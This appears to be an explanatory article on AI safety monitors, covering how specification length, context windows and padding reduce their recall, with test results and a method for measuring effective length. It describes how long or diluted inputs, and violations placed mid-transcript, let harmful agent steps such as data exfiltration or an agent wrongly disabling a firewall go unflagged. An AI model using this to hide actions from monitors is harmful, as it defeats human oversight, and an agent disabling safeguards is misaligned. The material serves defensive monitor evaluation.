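# Specification length versus input coverage in safety monitors with limited context

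## What shares a monitor's context, and how to calculate the shares

A safety monitor is an AI model that reads a piece of text and judges whether it breaks given rules. Companies use monitors to screen what users type to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. They also use them to check the transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Small models that only do monitoring are often called guardrails or guard models. The rules are the monitor's specification, though companies may call them a policy, a constitution or a system prompt. The text being judged is the content.

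Many monitors receive their specification as text in the same request as the content, and the request has a maximum size. Each added rule therefore leaves less room for the content. If the content is long, the monitor may read only part of it before giving a verdict, and a verdict of "safe" looks the same whether the monitor read the first tenth of a report or all of it. The share of the content that the monitor reads before giving its verdict is its input coverage.

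The verdict is usually short. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, generates the word "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories of harm in the text, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation. Shieldstral, a guard model from Mistral AI, answers "yes" or "no" to a question about the content. Its model card (the developer's page describing the model), *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, shows how to turn the probabilities of those two words into a score between 0 and 1. The operator then picks a threshold and flags everything above it.

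Two rates describe how well a monitor separates violating inputs from harmless ones. Recall is the share of violating inputs that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, and a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without the false positive rate. Meta reports both for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a small model built to detect attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's English test, while its predecessor flagged 21.2%.

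Even with the better of those results, someone has to review the flags, because about half of them can be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, the monitor catches 97 or 98 of them and also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged also depends on their content. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports three tests on ordinary questions about images, and the company assumed all the questions were safe. Its monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of questions about diagrams and 6% of questions about documents.

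### Tokens and the context window

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare names and strings of code break into several. Different tokenizers give different counts for the same text, so anyone budgeting a monitor's context should count with that monitor's tokenizer. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens a page. At that rate, a 42,000-token document is roughly 105 pages.

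The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* counts everything in the request: the system prompt, all messages, documents, tool results and tool definitions. It also counts the model's answer and any reasoning the model writes out before answering. Prompt caching lowers the price of text that a developer sends repeatedly, such as a monitor's rules, but the cached text takes up the same amount of space.

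### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

A monitor's rules can be stored in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed during use. Meta trained Llama Prompt Guard 2 on a large collection of known attacks, and the model labels a text "malicious" if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. The model receives only the text to be checked, with no written rule and, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, no particular prompt structure required. The specification therefore takes up no context, but a company that wants a different rule has to train the model further.

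The alternative is to write the rules into the prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card, which covers a monitor derived from gpt-oss, calls this "bring your own policy". The operator puts the policy in the system message and the content in the user message, and the model uses the policy to reason about the content. A team can change a definition and apply it the same day, without retraining. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, describes policy length as a "context budget". The guide also says that a conventional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on its specific task, at lower cost.

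Many monitors fall somewhere in between. Llama Guard 3 learned its categories of harm in training, but its standard template lists all 14 in the prompt on every call, so they use tokens even though the operator never typed them. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 has a built-in list of harms and also accepts a custom policy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes an earlier model that takes a single prompt containing the user's message, the chatbot's response and the safety policy, all within 128,000 tokens.

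A specification's length includes more than its rules. OpenAI recommends that a policy prompt contain instructions, definitions, criteria and worked examples, and that the instruction about the answer's format appear at least twice. Shieldstral needs a fixed system message, a line stating how strict to be, and the question. The monitor has to process all of this text again on each call, so all of it counts toward the specification's length.

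### The windows of current monitors

A large general-purpose model can also serve as a monitor when given rules and a text to judge. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the company's cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for classification and other high-volume work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes one of the more expensive models. With these models included, the largest available context window is about two thousand times the size of the smallest.

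| Monitor | Maker | Context window, in tokens | Where the rules are | What it writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | 512 | Weights | A label |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | Mistral AI | 32,000 advised; 256,000 in theory | Prompt | One token |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 128,000 | Weights, or prompt if the operator supplies a policy | Labels, with optional reasoning |
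| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 131,072 (from the underlying gpt-oss) | Prompt | Reasoning and a label |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 | Prompt | Up to 128,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,050,000 | Prompt | Up to 128,000 tokens |

A model's advertised context window is usually larger than the space available for content. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which is its window minus the 128,000 tokens of its longest possible answer. Price can set a lower practical limit. OpenAI doubles the input rate for the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so one request of 900,000 input tokens costs $18, while four requests of 225,000 cost $9 in total. Splitting the text this way means paying for the rules four times, but it is still cheaper unless the rules are enormous.

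### The budget

Write W for the context window, S for the specification with all its wrapping, and R for the room set aside for reasoning and the answer. The capacity left for content is

C = W − S − R.

If the content is L tokens long, one call covers C/L of it, or all of it when C is at least as large as L. Input coverage in a single pass is therefore min(1, C/L). To read everything, the operator has to cut the content into pieces, called chunks, and judge each in its own call. The number of calls is

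N = ceil(L/C),

where "ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. Each call carries its own copy of the specification, so the monitor reads L + N × S tokens of input in total. All this assumes that C is greater than zero and that the chunks lie end to end. Chunks that overlap, so that no cut falls in the middle of a violation, need more calls, and every extra call is another chance of a false alarm.

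R is the term people are most likely to guess at. For Shieldstral it is a single token. NVIDIA's sample code for Nemotron 3.5 allows 100 tokens when the model returns only labels and 500 when it reasons about a custom policy. OpenAI advises against capping gpt-oss-safeguard's output, so that the model has space to work through the rules. The space it will need is hard to predict. The smaller gpt-oss model averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem in a test of competition mathematics. A moderation verdict ought to need far fewer, but an operator who sets R at 500 for a reasoning model should check how often the model runs out of tokens before it outputs the label.

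Take a monitor with a window of 8,000 tokens and 500 of them reserved for reasoning and answer, and give it the 105-page document of 42,000 tokens. Three specifications of different lengths produce these results:

| Specification (S) | Left for content (C) | Covered in one pass | Calls to read everything | Total input tokens |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 500 | 7,000 | 16.7% | 6 | 45,000 |
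| 4,000 | 3,500 | 8.3% | 12 | 90,000 |
| 6,500 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 42 | 315,000 |

In a single pass, the monitor processes one sixth of the document, around 17 pages, with the shortest specification and two and a half pages with the longest.

Each token added to the specification displaces one token of content, so coverage falls linearly as the rules grow. The number of calls needed to read everything rises increasingly fast. Going from 500 to 4,000 tokens of rules adds six calls, while going from 4,000 to 6,500 adds thirty. Another 500 tokens would cut the capacity to 500 and double the calls to 84. Ignoring rounding, total input is the length of the content multiplied by (W − R)/(W − R − S), and the denominator approaches zero as the specification approaches the size of the available space. In the example, the multiplier is about 1.07 for 500 tokens of rules, 2.1 for 4,000 and 7.5 for 6,500.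 Adding a paragraph of rules therefore has little effect on total input when the specification fills a tenth of the available space, but a noticeable effect when it fills four fifths.

The cost can be modest. At ten cents per million input tokens, Anthropic's lowest listed price for Claude Haiku 5.5, reading a million such documents would cost $4,500 with the 500-token specification and $31,500 with the 6,500-token one, before output charges. Caching reduces the difference. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges 25% more than the normal input price for tokens on the call that first caches them, and a tenth of the normal price when later calls reuse them. At those rates, if all 41 later calls used the cached rules, the 315,000 tokens would cost as much as about 77,000 at the full price. Caching would not change the number of calls, which would still be 42, each with 1,000 tokens of content.

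Moving the rules into the weights reduces S to zero, but a small window can cancel the benefit. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has no specification in its prompt and writes no reasoning, so nearly all of its 512-token window is free for content. That still covers only 1.2% of the 42,000-token document per call, so reading all of it takes 83 calls. Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per call on an A100 data-center processor, so the 83 calls would take nearly eight seconds if run one after another. Meta recommends splitting long inputs and scanning the segments in parallel. A monitor with the 131,072-token window of gpt-oss-safeguard could hold the 6,500-token specification, reserve the same 500 tokens for its answer and still have 124,072 tokens left for content. It could read the whole document in one call, with 48,500 tokens of input including the specification.

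The formula also assumes that a single call applies all the rules. Mistral AI advises one policy per question for Shieldstral, which keeps S very small but multiplies the number of calls by the number of policies. If a document must be split into two chunks to keep each call within 32,000 tokens, asking ten separate questions about it takes 20 calls and more than 420,000 tokens of input. For a general verdict, Mistral AI suggests naming the categories in the instruction and asking one broad question about whether the content is unsafe. The monitor then reads the document only once, but the operator learns less about which rule the text broke.

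### What happens to the part that nobody read

Input coverage limits recall. Suppose that one short violating passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the 42,000-token document, and that the monitor reads from the beginning until it runs out of capacity. With the 4,000-token specification, it reads 8.3% of the text. Even if it recognizes every violation it reads, its recall on such documents is about 8%, assuming content goes through when it finds no violation. A monitor that recognizes 97.5% of the violations it reads does almost as well, so improving the model or the rules would barely raise recall until coverage improves. The false positive rate doesn't reveal the problem, because text that the monitor never reads can't cause a false alarm. Tests on short inputs don't reveal it either, because the monitor can read those inputs in full.

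The software around the model determines whether the unread text reaches its destination, and whoever wrote it may have made that choice without noticing. A system is fail-open if it lets content through when the monitor has not given a valid verdict on all of it, and fail-closed if it holds or blocks the content instead.

Both designs appear in any-guardrail, Mozilla.ai's software for running different guard models. Its code for Llama Guard 3 treats an input as acceptable unless the model's output contains the word "unsafe". Content therefore passes when the output is empty or garbled, so the design is fail-open on this point. The documentation for another guard model, WildGuard, specifies the opposite. If the verdict on the user's request is missing, or the software cannot interpret the verdict on a response, it treats the input as invalid and never passes the response as safe. Neither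 rule checks how much of the document the model received. If an earlier step had cut the text to its first sixth, a well-formed "safe" verdict would satisfy both rules, and by the definition above the system would be fail-open for the other five sixths.

Missing verdicts can be common on long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrail configurations on inputs of up to 32,768 words. At that length, the study's software could not interpret WildGuard's answer in 39.7% of cases. A fail-closed system built on WildGuard would hold back about two in five such inputs for that reason alone, including harmless ones. A fail-open system would let the same inputs through without a judgment.

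### The hard limit and the soft limit

All the arithmetic so far concerns a hard limit, the point at which the text no longer fits in the window. Exceeding it usually leaves a trace. If a request is larger than the window, Anthropic's interface returns the error "prompt is too long". If the request fits but leaves too little space for the answer, Claude models from the 4.5 generation onward start writing, stop when the window is full, and return a code that gives the reason. A monitor that reasons before it labels can therefore stop without giving a verdict. These traces don't appear if other software shortens the input first. A program that trims each document to size prevents the error by lowering input coverage. Anthropic's compaction feature replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary, and a monitor that works from the summary has not read the original.

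A monitor also has a soft limit, beyond which it still reads the whole text and returns a valid verdict, but the verdict is worse than it would have been on a shorter text. Anthropic tells developers to expect this of its own models and calls the decline in accuracy as the token count grows "context rot". Mistral AI gives both limits for Shieldstral. In theory the model supports 256,000 tokens, but the company trained it on sequences of up to 32,000 and recommends staying within that range. It also warns that very long documents can reduce reliability. Its documentation entry, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), lists only the 32,000 figure as the context size. Across the configurations that Chen and colleagues tested, average recall fell by about 50 percentage points between inputs of 256 words and inputs of 32,768 words.

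A larger window lets the software accept more text, which removes the hard limit, but it leaves the soft limit unchanged. How well the model uses the text still depends on its training and on how much other text surrounds the relevant passage. A 200-token threat makes up a fifth of a 1,000-token chunk but less than half a percent of the 42,000-token document. This fall in a violation's share of the input as harmless text is added is called dilution, and a larger window allows more of it. The monitor with the 8,000-token window and the 6,500-token specification had the worst figures in the example, but it would process the document in 42 calls, with very little other material around each passage. The 131,072-token monitor would also cover the whole document, but in one call, with each passage among a hundred pages of other material. Chunked reading has its own weaknesses, such as the risk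 of missing a violation whose parts fall in different chunks, so only a test can show which monitor would catch more violations.

The budget can include the soft limit once it has been measured. A monitor's effective length, E, is the longest content on which it still meets a stated detection target, such as 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The smaller of C and E then replaces C in the formula for the number of calls. If tests put the effective length of the 131,072-token monitor at 8,000 tokens, checking the 42,000-token document against the 6,500-token specification takes six calls and 81,000 input tokens, rather than the one call and 48,500 tokens calculated earlier. A million-token window would leave both figures unchanged if the effective length stayed at 8,000.

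## Finding out how much text the monitor can really judge

The budget depends on the monitor's effective length, which testers can find only by measuring how recall changes as the content grows. In the usual test, they take short passages whose correct verdicts are known, surround each with increasing amounts of harmless text, called padding, and count how many violations the monitor still flags. As long as the whole input fits in the context window, any loss of recall comes from the soft limit.

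Chen and colleagues ran this test on 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode. They drew violating and harmless prompts and chatbot responses from 17 existing safety test sets. They padded each passage with English Wikipedia text to one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768, and placed it at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points in between. The resulting test set has 30,400 inputs, of which 17,600 contain a violation.

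While average recall fell by the 50 points already mentioned, the share of harmless inputs that the monitors correctly passed fell by only 1.3. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Monitor | Recall at 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positive rate, 256 → 32,768 words |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 19% → 20% |
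| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 33% → 22% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0% | 77.5% | 70.1% | 50.1% | 32.4% | 11% → 5% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 77.2% | 59.8% | 23.6% | 19.8% | 14.6% | 11% → 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 8% → 2% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4% → 0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16% → 43% |

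At 256 words, WildGuard had higher recall than gpt-oss-safeguard. By 4,096 words, gpt-oss-safeguard's recall had fallen by two and a half points and WildGuard's by more than seventy. WildGuard's low recall at 32,768 words may be partly due to a hard limit, since its base model has a context window of about 32,000 tokens and that many words usually take up more tokens than that. But most of the drop happened by 4,096 words, which fit easily in the window.

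The nearly flat average for harmless inputs is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of these monitors drifted toward answering "safe", which lowered their false positive rates along with their recall. At 16,384 words, ShieldGemma passed every test input, harmful or not, which would give it 99% accuracy on traffic that is 99% harmless. A few monitors' false positive rates rose instead, mainly because the study counted an unreadable verdict on a harmless input as a false positive.

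If the monitor's scores have only drifted, a lower threshold for flagging can recover some of the lost recall. Qwen3Guard-Gen, one of the two models with a strict and a loose mode, has a middle label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as a flag. At 32,768 words, counting it raised recall from 10.3% to 33.5%, and the false positive rate from 1.1% to 4.8%. Strict mode's recall at 256 words was 87.9%, so the change recovered only part of the loss. A lower threshold can't help if violating and harmless inputs receive the same scores. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports nearly that result for a guardrail that compares texts with stored examples. On inputs over 1,000 tokens, a harmful input had a 55% chance of outscoring a harmless one, compared with 50% for random scores.

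### Dilution does more damage than length

Padding lengthens the input and also dilutes the violation. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of 8,800 inputs by repeating the violating passage until it filled the target length. These inputs are as long as the padded ones but contain only the violation.

| Content around the violation | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Change, in points |
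| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Harmless padding | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Copies of the same violation | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

If the two effects add up, length accounts for about a third of the loss and dilution for the rest. The two sets already differ by nine points at 256 words, probably because many of the passages are much shorter than that, so most of the input is already padding. Recall also falls as the passage's share of the input shrinks. For prompts, it was 73.7% when the violation made up at least half of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For responses, it fell from 83.5% to 33.6%.

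The one-third estimate for length may be too low. An input made only of copies gives the monitor hundreds of chances to detect the violation, so the control measures the effect of length under very favorable conditions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five general-purpose models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, within the lengths the developers claimed to support. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. Those tasks require several steps of reasoning, which many moderation verdicts do not, but applying a complicated policy may be more like those tasks than like a simple search for threats.

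### From attention to verdict

The loss from dilution can be traced through the model's attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes a token. Attention has many parallel units, called heads, and the weights within each head add up to 1. More padding therefore spreads this fixed total over more tokens.

Suppose that a violating passage has k tokens, that the padding has n, and that a head gives each token of the passage r times the weight of a padding token. The passage's share of the attention is then

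kr / (kr + n).

If the passage has 100 tokens and r is 20, the passage receives 95% of the attention with 100 tokens of padding, 17% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The head's weighting of the violation relative to the padding is the same in all three cases. To keep the share constant, r would have to grow in proportion to the padding.

Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the guard models at the last token of the input, where the model computes the scores for its verdict. As the input grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the violating passage fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1, while the padding's share rose. The passage therefore still received far more attention than its share of the input would predict. When copies of the violation replaced the padding, attention on the violation was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

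The model computes one number for "unsafe" and another for "safe", and the larger one decides the verdict. As padding increased, the unsafe number minus the safe number shrank in all six models, and in several it dropped below zero for many inputs. Violations that had narrowly been judged unsafe were then judged safe. With repeated violations, the difference stayed level or rose slightly in most models.

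Attention, score difference and recall were also positively correlated after the researchers controlled for input length. The partial correlations were 0.65 between attention and score difference, 0.83 between score difference and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. Some other cause could still affect all three, so the researchers also intervened directly on inputs of 8,192 words or more. Recall was 47.8% with the full input visible. It rose to 70.2% when they hid everything but the violating passage and the model's standard template, and fell to 24.0% when they left the same amount of padding visible instead of the passage. Shortening the input therefore helped only if the violation stayed visible. Since the violation was hidden in the 24.0% case, that result suggests that some of the flags counted as detections on long inputs are false alarms on documents that happen to contain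 violations.

A second intervention increased the attention that selected heads gave to the violation. In each model, the top 5% of heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention to it. Multiplying these heads' attention to the violation by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads is therefore part of the cause, but the gain is much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the padding.

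### Dilution in classifiers that average

Dilution has its simplest form in probes, which are small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activations instead of its written answer. Because the larger model computes those activations anyway, a probe adds very little cost. One common design gives every token a score and averages the scores. If the tokens of the violation average a and those of the padding average b, the probe's output is

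b + (a − b) × k / (k + n),

which approaches b as n grows, however alarming the violation is.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts that combined a harmful request with whole code repositories. A similar set of harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They ran the same tests on three Gemini models given written instructions to do the classification.

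| Classifier | Violations missed in short prompts | Violations missed in very long prompts | False positive rate on very long harmless prompts |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that takes the highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
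| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

Taking the highest score among short windows avoids dilution, because padding can't lower a maximum. But the longer the input, the more likely it is that some harmless phrase will score highly. One probe that used the maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long inputs also worked. An attention probe trained that way missed 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

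Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did no worse on the long prompts than on the short ones. The comparison is loose because the short and long sets used different harmful requests. The researchers also put each request at the very beginning, at the very end or just before the last code repository, where it may be easier to find. Still, Flash and Pro missed far fewer requests than Flash Lite did on the same long prompts, so a severe loss of accuracy on very long prompts is not inevitable.

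### Frontier models on long agent transcripts

An agent's transcript is harder to monitor than a chatbot prompt because the padding is the agent's ordinary work. A coding agent may run thousands of commands, and a harmful command can look much like the rest. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) notes that such transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas earlier tests of agent monitors rarely went beyond 100,000.

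The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors. In one test, they took a clean transcript from a real coding session and added an obviously malicious step to one of the agent's commands, such as sending the user's data to an outside address. In the other, they took transcripts in which an agent wrongly disabled a firewall, a subtler violation, and joined them to clean transcripts. They adjusted each model's prompt until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They didn't measure the false positive rate more precisely than that, so comparing one model's results across lengths is more reliable than comparing different models.

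After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the monitors missed the subtle actions 2 to 30 times as often as when the same actions stood alone. The ratio alone doesn't give the absolute recall, since a thirtyfold increase could take the miss rate from 0.1% to 3% or from 3% to 90%. But in some conditions detection almost disappeared. With 500,000 tokens before the violation and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without reasoning first had a detection rate of only 5%. The obvious malicious commands also became harder to detect, and none of the monitors caught all of them at the longer length.

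More reasoning usually raised recall. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 lost much less recall when Martin and Roger padded the transcripts on both sides. But GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when all the padding came first, and Opus did not use the extra budget. An operator who pays for more reasoning should therefore check that the monitor does reason more, and that this improves its verdicts at the relevant transcript lengths. Reminders within the transcript and repeated checks during a session also recovered some of the lost recall.

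Developers have released stronger models since that test, and a newer model may do better. The effect also varies too much between models for an average to predict how a particular one will do. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested seven models on an unusual monitoring task. The models compared two runs of the same agent session to detect whether one customer's data had leaked to another. Average accuracy declined smoothly as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, but no single model followed that pattern. Two declined, by up to 39 points, and the other five held steady or improved.

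### Position, share and wording

A violation's position in the input can matter as much as the input's length. In Chen and colleagues' test, recall was generally higher for violations at the beginning or end than for those in the middle. For prompts, this gap grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384, then narrowed at 32,768 because detection at the end also got worse. For chatbot responses, recall was highest at the beginning at every length, and no better at the end than in the middle. Martin and Roger also found the middle hardest, especially for a monitor that did not reason.

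Other tests give a different order. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments into numbered lists. They asked three general-purpose models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to give the numbers of the harmful ones. At 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 did best on harmful sentences in the first third of the list, less well in the middle and worst at the end. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, a company that builds retrieval tools for AI applications, found no notable effect of position when models had to retrieve a single fact from a long text. The order evidently depends on the model and the task, so an operator has to measure it for the monitor in use. Testing only at the end, where text is easiest to add, could greatly overstate the monitor's recall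 in the middle.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also varied how much of the content was harmful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and made more mistakes among those they flagged. When they held the length fixed and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%, both recall (the share of harmful sentences found) and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful) improved. Performance across harmful and harmless sentences was best at around 25% harmful, because above that the models mislabeled more of the harmless sentences.

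The models' estimates of the harmful share stayed close to the true figure even when they picked the wrong sentences. A monitor could therefore flag a plausible number of passages over a month and still flag the wrong ones. When Llama 3 judged the same sentences one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic comments but flagged 37% of all comments, when only 11% were toxic. Longer lists made the models flag fewer comments and miss more of the toxic ones, so an operator who shortens the content to raise recall should expect more false alarms.

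Explicit abuse was also easier to detect than implied abuse, which often contains no offensive words. Chroma found a similar pattern in ordinary retrieval across 18 models. Performance fell faster with input length when the target passage was worded less like the question. A monitor's rule plays the same role as the question, so a threat that uses the rule's vocabulary may remain detectable at 50,000 tokens while a veiled one is missed at 5,000. A single effective length for all violations is therefore likely to be too long for subtle ones.

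### Setting an effective length

An operator can find a monitor's effective length in six steps.

1. Choose the target before testing, with both a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate. If the monitor misses the target on short passages, more room for content won't help, and the operator needs a better monitor or better rules.
2. Collect short violating passages of the kinds the monitor is supposed to catch, including subtle ones, and harmless passages that resemble them. Check that people agree on the correct verdicts.
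3. Collect padding from the monitor's real traffic. A monitor for coding agents needs agent transcripts, and one for legal documents needs contracts.
4. Put the same passages into inputs of increasing length, doubling each time up to the capacity C, at five positions from beginning to end. Using the same passages throughout ensures that a change in recall comes from the padding.
5. Run the monitor with its full specification, reasoning setting and threshold, exactly as it will operate. Record recall for each length and position, and the false positive rate for each length.
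6. Find the longest tested length at which the monitor meets both parts of the target, at that length and every shorter one. Use that length as the maximum content per call.

In symbols, let R(ℓ, p) be the recall at length ℓ and position p, F(ℓ) the false positive rate at that length, and R* and F* the two targets. The effective length is the largest tested L for which

R(ℓ, p) ≥ R* for every position p, and F(ℓ) ≤ F*, at every tested length ℓ up to L.

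The condition covers every shorter length because recall doesn't always fall steadily as text gets longer. In Chen and colleagues' test, one NVIDIA guard model's recall dropped to 17% at 4,096 words and recovered to 25% at 32,768. The condition covers every position because a monitor can have a high average and still do poorly at some positions. If it catches 95% of violations at the two ends and 70% at the three points between, its average is exactly 80%, but it misses 30% of the violations at those three points.

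The false positive rate needs to be measured separately at each length, since it can rise as well as fall. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless agent transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones.

The table of guard models at the start of this section indicates what results to expect. With a target of 80% recall, averaged over positions and ignoring false positives, gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard have an effective length of 4,096 words. WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard have an effective length of only 256, and the other three monitors never reach the target. Lowering the target to 70% extends gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard to 16,384 words, YuFeng-XGuard to 4,096 and WildGuard to 1,024. If the false positive rate also had to be 1% or less, none of the seven would qualify at any length. Some of the harmless passages came from test sets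 designed to look dangerous, so false positive rates on ordinary traffic are likely to be lower, but an operator would have to confirm that.

Small samples can make the result look more precise than it is. If a monitor flags 186 of 200 violating passages, its measured recall is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 89%, so the test has not shown that recall is at least 90%. If it flags 372 of 400, the measured recall is the same, but the interval starts just above 90%. Confirming a low false positive rate takes even more data. An operator who sees no false alarms among 300 harmless inputs can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

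The cost is rarely an obstacle. With 200 violating and 200 harmless passages, five positions and eight lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, the test uses about 510 million tokens of content. At ten cents per million, that comes to $51, plus the cost of the rules and the monitor's output. The operator should repeat the test after changing the model, the specification or the amount of reasoning, because any of them can change the length at which recall becomes too low.

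### Limits of synthetic tests

An inserted passage may be easier to find than a real violation because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on genuine transcripts into which they had inserted one-line attacks. The model became much better at detecting similar insertions, but its improvement on the padded firewall transcripts was not statistically significant. It may have learned to notice commands that looked out of place. Measuring effective length with crude insertions can therefore greatly overstate how long a transcript can be before the monitor misses a harmful step that fits the agent's task.

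The choice of padding also affects the result. Chen and colleagues tested padding other than Wikipedia text. Between the shortest and longest inputs, average recall across six monitors fell from 69% to 27% with real chat conversations and from 84% to 49% with computer code. Padding on the same topic as the violation raised recall by about 2 to 4 points compared with random padding, perhaps because related text kept the input focused on the risk. Chroma found that adding even one sentence resembling the right answer made models less accurate, and that some such sentences reduced accuracy more than others. Similar text can thus help or hurt, depending on whether the model could mistake it for the passage it needs to find.

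The choice of padding can make false alarms look rarer than they are. Chen and colleagues discarded any piece of Wikipedia text that one of several guard models had flagged. This kept accidental violations out of the harmless inputs, but it also removed the passages most likely to cause false alarms. Real long documents contain many such passages, like a history of poisoning or a security team's notes on an attack, and the number grows with length. Operators should therefore have people check the padding and keep passages that look alarming but are harmless.

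Most of these tests also put the whole violation in one place, so they don't measure the effective length for harm that builds up over many separate steps. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that their shuffled sentences lack the coherence of real text, which may make the task easier. The best check is a set of real long inputs in which people have already found violations. The operator can run the monitor on each full input and then on a short excerpt around the violation. If it flags most of the excerpts but misses many of the full inputs, the synthetic test overestimated the effective length.

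## Deciding how long the rules should be

The tests in the previous section lengthen the content and hold the specification fixed, but the operator also has to choose the specification's length. The policies that companies write for people are often too long to paste in whole. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky's moderation policy has 3,014 words, X's 9,412, TikTok's 10,643 and Meta's 26,298. At about four tokens for every three words, Meta's policy would take up about 35,000 tokens, more than the 32,000 Mistral AI recommends for a whole Shieldstral request.

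Extra text in the rules is useful when it settles a case the monitor would otherwise have to guess at, such as whether a threat made by a character in a short story counts as a threat. But it leaves less room for content, as the budget formula shows, and it can reduce accuracy because the model has more rules to sort through.

### OpenAI's guidance for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI and ROOST give the most specific advice on length. They write that gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable output with a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly a page to a page and a half, works best. A shorter policy may lack detail, and a longer one may confuse the model. For a policy with several categories, they recommend compressing each category to 300 to 600 tokens, including one or two examples each of violations and of acceptable content. Ten such categories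 would fill 3,000 to 6,000 tokens.

The model can apply several policies in one call, but OpenAI found "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" as it added policies. The guide doesn't give the size of that loss or the test results behind the 400-to-600 range, and it tells operators to experiment, so the range is a starting point for one model.

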